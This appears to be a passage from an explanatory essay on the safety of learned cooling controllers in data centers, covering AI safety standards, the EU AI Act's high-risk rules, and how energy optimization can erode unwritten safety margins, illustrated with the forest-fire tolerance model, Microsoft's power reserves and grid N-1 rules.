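In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Machine checking largely removes the first of Littlewood and Strigini's problems, because a small, well-tested program verifies every step. Such AI systems should also make control guarantees easier to obtain. They could search for a barrier function or a contraction metric, or for a new certificate each time engineers retrain a policy, and a checker could reject the wrong ones.

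The model and the specification then become the bottleneck, and in cooling they mostly were already. The proof for the toy room takes a few lines. It is harder to establish that w stays below 0.3 and that one unit of cooling removes one degree, and a theorem can't establish either. An AI could suggest experiments to measure these quantities, show that two rules conflict, or propose a rule that the plant managers had forgotten. The experiments would still need time on a real plant, and the managers would still have to decide whether the rules describe what they want.

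### Standards and official guidance

Standards bodies have mostly responded by separating the AI from the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a learned model that decides when to shut a machine down
- conventional safety functions that protect equipment under an AI's control, like the interlocks at the ENEOS plant
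- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

It also sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them, can do so only with additional methods, or have no adequate methods yet. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that does.

This separation makes a low violation rate easier to demonstrate by testing. A safety cutoff acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand instead of per hour. SIL 2 requires a failure chance below 1 in 100, which 299 successful tests in a row demonstrate with 95% confidence. Suppose a learned controller has at most 13 violations a year, also with 95% confidence, and is backed up by a cutoff with this test record. If the two fail independently, they fail together at most 0.13 times a year, or about once in eight years. The confidence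 in this combined limit is 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. The controller alone would need about 200,000 hours, or 23 years, without a violation to demonstrate the same rate with 95% confidence. The combined limit holds only if the cutoff tests resemble real emergencies.

Security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives non-binding guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It advises operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

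Several of the risks the guidance lists match problems from the cooling trials. Models lose accuracy when a process changes, and engineers may struggle to diagnose an error in a model they cannot interpret. It also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. This weakens any safety plan in which people are the backup, and a long record without incidents makes the problem worse because operators get less practice.

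### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, classifies some AI in critical infrastructure as "high-risk". According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this category covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate or require a proof of safety.

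These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product from August 2, 2028. AI in machinery, which would include many chillers, will mainly follow the EU's machinery rules, with new requirements also due by that date.

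The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization does not qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still counts if its failure would endanger human health and safety.

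Most learned cooling controllers would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because their purpose is to save energy. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft guidelines from the European Commission require a safety component in critical infrastructure to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude functions that only optimize. A learned safety filter that protects servers from overheating could count as a safety component, while the learned policy whose actions it corrects might not.

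The text leaves some doubt about whether a controller is a safety component if its failure would ruin servers but injure nobody. The general definition includes components whose failure endangers property, but the exception for optimizers mentions only health and safety. The classification may also depend on the site. An optimizer for a district heating network could endanger people if it failed during a severe frost, so there is a stronger case for classifying it as a safety component than one that saves fan power in a server room with independent cutoffs.

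Systems in service before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their designs change significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An operator who installs a learned controller in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements. Regulators may have to decide whether frequent retraining counts as a significant design change.

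## Whether optimization uses up unwritten safety margins

A controller can satisfy its proof, its tests and the law, and still leave a plant with less time to recover from a failure that nobody listed. This concern is older than learned control. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a physics paper from the late 1990s, Carlson and Doyle argued that systems tuned to withstand expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones, a condition they named highly optimized tolerance. One of their examples is the power grid, which withstands most faults but can collapse after a small one.

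### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle explain the idea with a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square has a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterward. If the owner plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees up to a critical density, then falls toward zero because nearly all the trees are connected and one spark can burn most of them. An owner who knows where sparks usually land can do better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. When Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always on the square that raised the expected yield most, the yield passed 0.9.

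Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, so the best design puts them close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model. The best area for a patch of trees is

s = (c / p)^(2/3)

where p is how often sparks land in that part of the forest, and c depends on how much space firebreaks take. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the patches are a hundred times larger.

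This works well while sparks land in the expected pattern. If they become equally likely to land anywhere, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. A randomly planted forest does worse on average, but small changes like these affect it little.

The model illustrates a mechanism and is weak evidence about any real system. Carlson and Doyle themselves call it "at best remotely connected with forest management". In the solution by Newman and colleagues, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer for each tenfold increase in that size, compared with only about 3 times rarer in records of real forest fires.

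### The argument applied to a guarantee

In a cooling plant, the disturbance set corresponds to the expected sparks. The forest then suggests an argument about controllers with worst-case guarantees:

1. An optimizer saves energy by moving the plant toward its written limits.
2. The distance that the old controller kept from those limits also protected the plant against events outside the disturbance set.
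3. The guarantee puts no value on that protection. A room held at 24 °C satisfies it no better than a room held just below 27 °C.

If all three premises are true, replacing an unproven controller with a provably safe one can make the plant less safe against unlisted events.

The toy room shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a chiller fails and leaves the cooling short by 0.5 degrees per step. The table shows how long the room takes to warm from its planned temperature to the written limit of 27 °C, and to 32 °C, the highest inlet temperature ASHRAE allows for class A1 servers.

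| Planned temperature | Controller | Time to 27 °C | Time to 32 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 °C (x = 0) | Cautious hand-tuned loop | 30 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 26.4 °C (x = 2.4) | Robust MPC | 6 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 26.7 °C (x = 2.7) | Robust MPC with a better model | 3 minutes | 53 minutes |

The disturbance is in fact half as large as the engineer used to assume, so the better model is correct, and the guarantee is as valid as before. But using that model halves the time between a chiller failure and the room reaching its limit. The real room can also be warmer than planned, and under either robust planner it may already be at the 27 °C limit when the chiller fails, which leaves no time.

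### Savings that add protection

An optimizer pushes toward a temperature limit whenever a warmer room costs less to run, because the cheapest plan is to run the room at the limit. But controllers change more than the room temperature, and some of the changes that produced savings in the trials probably left the plant better protected, as when Google's operators spread the cooling load over more equipment.

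With fans, this can save energy because power rises with the cube of speed. Six fans at full speed use 6 units of power, while ten fans at 60% speed move the same amount of air using 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16 units. Running ten is also safer. If one fails, the other nine can speed up to 67% and replace all of the lost airflow, whereas losing one of six cuts the room's airflow by a sixth until a spare starts.

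*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the pursuit of efficiency in supply chains keeps eroding the margins that hold them stable, but that enough diversity among suppliers can remove this fragility entirely.

An optimizer could add protection by running more fans but remove it by running fewer chillers. Luo and colleagues expected two chillers at a light load to use more energy than one, so an optimizer will tend to switch the second one off. If the first then fails, the second may need several minutes to start.

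Google's AI and the best policy in the DCVerse simulation both sometimes used colder water, which adds a little protection if the pumps keep running. Eight cubic meters of water can absorb about 33 megajoules more if it is one degree colder, which is the heat a 400-kilowatt room produces in 84 seconds.

*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) takes a similar view of engineered systems in general. It warns that highly reliable systems may be brittle when something unmodeled happens, but says there is no intrinsic conflict between reliability and the ability to recover. For a cooling plant, an engineer therefore has to check whether each energy saving helps or hurts the plant's ability to recover, because energy figures alone do not show this.

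### What the old margins were worth

The old distance from the limit did give operators some extra time after a cooling failure. Lin and colleagues list warmer set points among the trends that shorten this time. Another is "right-sizing", or matching the cooling equipment closely to the heat from the servers. Warmer set points let the room overheat sooner, while right-sizing reduces the spare capacity that lets it recover afterward. If the cooling capacity exactly matched the heat, a room that had warmed up would never cool down again, and in the toy room u could never exceed 0. A controller that only raises the temperature doesn't reduce the spare capacity, but the owner may later use it up by adding servers.

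The old margins were also often poorly matched to the risks. Probably few of the people who kept rooms cold calculated how much extra time this would give them after a particular failure. In a densely packed room, it gives them very little. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* (2014), a vendor article, summarizes a Dell study of how long servers last without cooling. Supplying air at 18 °C instead of 25 °C delayed overheating by about 45 seconds in a room with 150 watts of equipment per square foot, but by only 5 seconds at 350 watts.

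At the higher density, putting the fans on backup power extended the time available after a failure from ten seconds to five minutes. According to Upsite, Dell concluded that the energy saved by running warmer would typically more than pay for this. An operator who runs warmer and backs up the fans therefore uses less energy and has far more time after a failure. This is a strong objection to treating every degree of warmer operation as a loss of safety, although it depends on someone spending part of the savings on protection.

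Colder supply air helped more in lightly loaded rooms. In another study that Upsite summarizes, cabinets with a 2.5-kilowatt load lasted 3 minutes 15 seconds with supply air at 18 °C, but only 1 minute 15 seconds at 24 °C. The extra two minutes may be enough for a generator to start and restore the fans, so an optimizer that raised the temperature in such a room would remove useful protection.

How much protection the toy room loses also depends on which temperature matters. Servers do not fail the moment the air reaches 27 °C. If the real danger starts at 32 °C, the better model removes 3 of 56 minutes of protection, rather than 3 of 6. Most of the margin then lies above the written limit, where a controller that obeys the limit cannot use it up, but people can still do so by raising the limit after a few good years. A formal guarantee may encourage this by making the old limit look needlessly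 strict.

### Reserves as constraints

An operator who wants to recover some of the lost time can write it into the planner's constraints. If the chiller failed, the toy room would warm by one degree in ten minutes, or two steps, so a ten-minute reserve caps the planned temperature at x = 2.0. This cap still applies however accurate the planner's model becomes.

Keeping a reserve need not take much extra power. A plan at 2.0 is 0.7 °C cooler than one at 2.7. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that a chiller saves about 3.5% of its power for each degree that its set point rises. If the chilled water had to be cooler by the same amount as the plan, the chiller would use about 2.5% more power.

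This version counts from the planned temperature and assumes no other disturbance occurs during the failure. A worst-case version is stricter. With a disturbance of 0.3 on top of the lost cooling, the room warms by 0.8 per step, so it must be at 1.4 or below when the chiller fails. Since the room can be 0.6 warmer than planned, the plan must stay at or below 0.8. A better model is useful again here, because if it halves the disturbance bound to 0.15, the room warms by at most 0.65 per step and is at most 0.3 warmer than planned, so the plan can go up to 1.4. The operator saves energy and still has the full ten minutes in the worst case.

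Microsoft has made this kind of trade with electrical power. *Flex*, by Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, describes server rooms with four uninterruptible power supplies. Traditionally, each supply carried at most 75% of its capacity so that three could take over if the fourth failed. Flex uses this reserve to power up to 33% more servers. It relies on ordinary software and an optimizer, with no learned controller, but it is an example of a company deliberately replacing idle reserve with a written constraint.

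If one supply fails when the room is at full load, the load on the other three jumps to 133% of their capacity. With batteries near the end of their life, they can carry this for about 10 seconds. Within that time, software slows some servers down and switches off others whose work can move elsewhere. The optimizer that decides where to install servers must therefore ensure that, whichever supply fails, shedding load can bring the other three back within capacity. In the first deployments, detecting a failure and shedding the load nearly always took 3.5 seconds or less.

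Those deployments used only 42% of the reserve, because older batteries and transformers could not support the rest. Microsoft's *Power Efficiency and Sustainability* reports that by June 2023 the company had reduced the reserve in its most modern data centers to zero.

The idle reserve also protected against failures that the design did not have to cover. Rooms in Microsoft's records reached peaks of 65 to 80% of the power allotted to their servers. If a traditional room loses two of its four supplies at a peak of 80%, about a sixth of its racks lose power because they depend on exactly those two. The other two supplies then carry the remaining racks at 100% of their capacity, so no load has to be shed. In a room that has filled its reserve with equally busy servers, the same double failure raises the load on the remaining supplies to 133% of their capacity. The software might still shed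 enough load in time, but the constraint guarantees this only for a single failure.

Other software uses up the same slack. Cloud companies often install more servers than their power supply could support if they all drew peak power at once. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, raised the excess it could safely install from about 6% to about 12% by predicting which customers' machines it could slow down.

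But Microsoft tests its replacement for the reserve with a background service that regularly injects failures and sends fake commands to check that real ones would work. Few operators have probably tested the protection that a cold room happened to give them. An untested margin may be smaller than people assume, so a smaller reserve with regular tests could be the better choice.

Zhang and colleagues expect that data centers could use their spare cooling in the same way, since rising temperatures leave several minutes to respond. This is reasonable for many air-cooled rooms but much riskier for liquid-cooled processors, where there may be only seconds to respond.

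### Events that are not on the list

Constraints for particular failures protect only against the failures that somebody lists. Power grid operators have some experience with this problem because they follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to remain fully functional if any single piece of equipment, such as a transmission line, fails (*Curing critical links in oscillator networks as power grid models*, 2015).

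Once such a rule is part of the problem, an optimizer can push the system right up to it, as with any other limit. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center with Workload Flexibility* (2026) calculates how large a data center a simulated grid could support. At one site, postponing less urgent computing cuts the power needed in the critical hour from 3,975.8 to 3,193.3 megawatts, which makes room for a larger data center. In one of the plans, the outage of a single line adds 264.4 megawatts and uses up the remaining headroom, so the grid meets the rule but has no margin for a second failure at that hour.

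Even a listed failure can cause more damage than the constraint allows for. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017) simulates a small grid that passes the usual N-1 check, which covers only the steady power flows after a line fails. In the first second, however, the flows swing before they settle. One swing overloads a second line, and the resulting cascade disconnects the whole grid. A reserve constraint for a cooling plant could have the same weakness if it used the final temperature after a chiller failure and ignored a brief earlier peak.

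Real grids have also failed in ways that their lists did not cover. On April 28, 2025, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid had been N-1 secure that morning by the operators' calculations. High voltage then made power plants disconnect, which raised the voltage further, and the collapse took about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, calls it "a first of its kind event". The blackout shows that a check against listed failures may reveal little about an unlisted one, though it is not evidence against learned controllers.

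An engineer can partly avoid this problem by defining the reserve by a failure's effect, so that nobody has to foresee the cause. A ten-minute reserve against a cooling shortfall of 0.5 per step helps whether a compressor has broken, a valve has stuck or a technician has closed the wrong pipe. But the engineer still has to choose the size and duration of the shortfall. The toy room would need a plan at or below 1.8 to last the 12 minutes that a chiller took to restart in the simulation by Lin and colleagues. No practical temperature margin would have covered the hours-long cooling failure in Aurora.

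Designers can also limit how much damage any one event can do. Newman and colleagues changed the forest owner's goal so that large losses count more heavily. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the owner values the result at

(1 − s)^α / α

With α = 1, the owner maximizes the average yield. With a negative α, the value falls without limit as s approaches 1, so the owner avoids designs in which one fire could burn everything. In simulations on a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The owner gives up very little timber to rule out total loss, though Newman and colleagues note that the sacrifice could be larger in other models.

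They also conjecture that the more cautious design will do better when sparks land in unexpected places or a firebreak has a gap, because its largest patches are smaller. Carlson and Doyle similarly suggest accepting less than the maximum yield to protect against such surprises. A data center could apply the same idea by limiting how many servers depend on one cooling loop. Like firebreaks, separate loops cost money and take up space, but they can contain a failure that nobody predicted, provided that they do not share controls or power and are not subject to the same maintenance mistakes.

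### Missing measurements

No known study has measured ride-through time or spare cooling capacity before and after a learned controller took over. The published cooling trials mostly compare energy use and, in some cases, temperature violations. It is therefore unknown whether learned controllers have reduced the reserves of real plants, but the argument from highly optimized tolerance is a good reason to measure them.

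The closest experiments concern the barriers that separate cold aisles from the rest of the room. These barriers save energy (22% in one study that Tradat and colleagues cite), but their effect on ride-through time is less clear. One study that Tradat and colleagues cite found that enclosing the cold aisle made ride-through time five times as long, while another suggested that an enclosure could shorten it when a fan fails. Lin and colleagues explain that the result depends partly on which cooling equipment has backup power. Engineers could not have used the energy savings to predict the effect on ride-through time.

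An operator could make a first estimate of a learned controller's reserve against a lost chiller from ordinary temperature records and one controlled test of how fast the room warms when a chiller stops. In the toy room, the ordinary feedback loop with its set point at x = 2 lets the room range from 1.4 to 2.6, so its reserve is between 4 and 16 minutes. A robust planner that holds its plan at 2.4 lets the room range from 1.8 to 3.0, so its reserve is between 0 and 12 minutes. An operator who reported the shortest reserve alongside the energy savings would know how much reserve had been given up for them.
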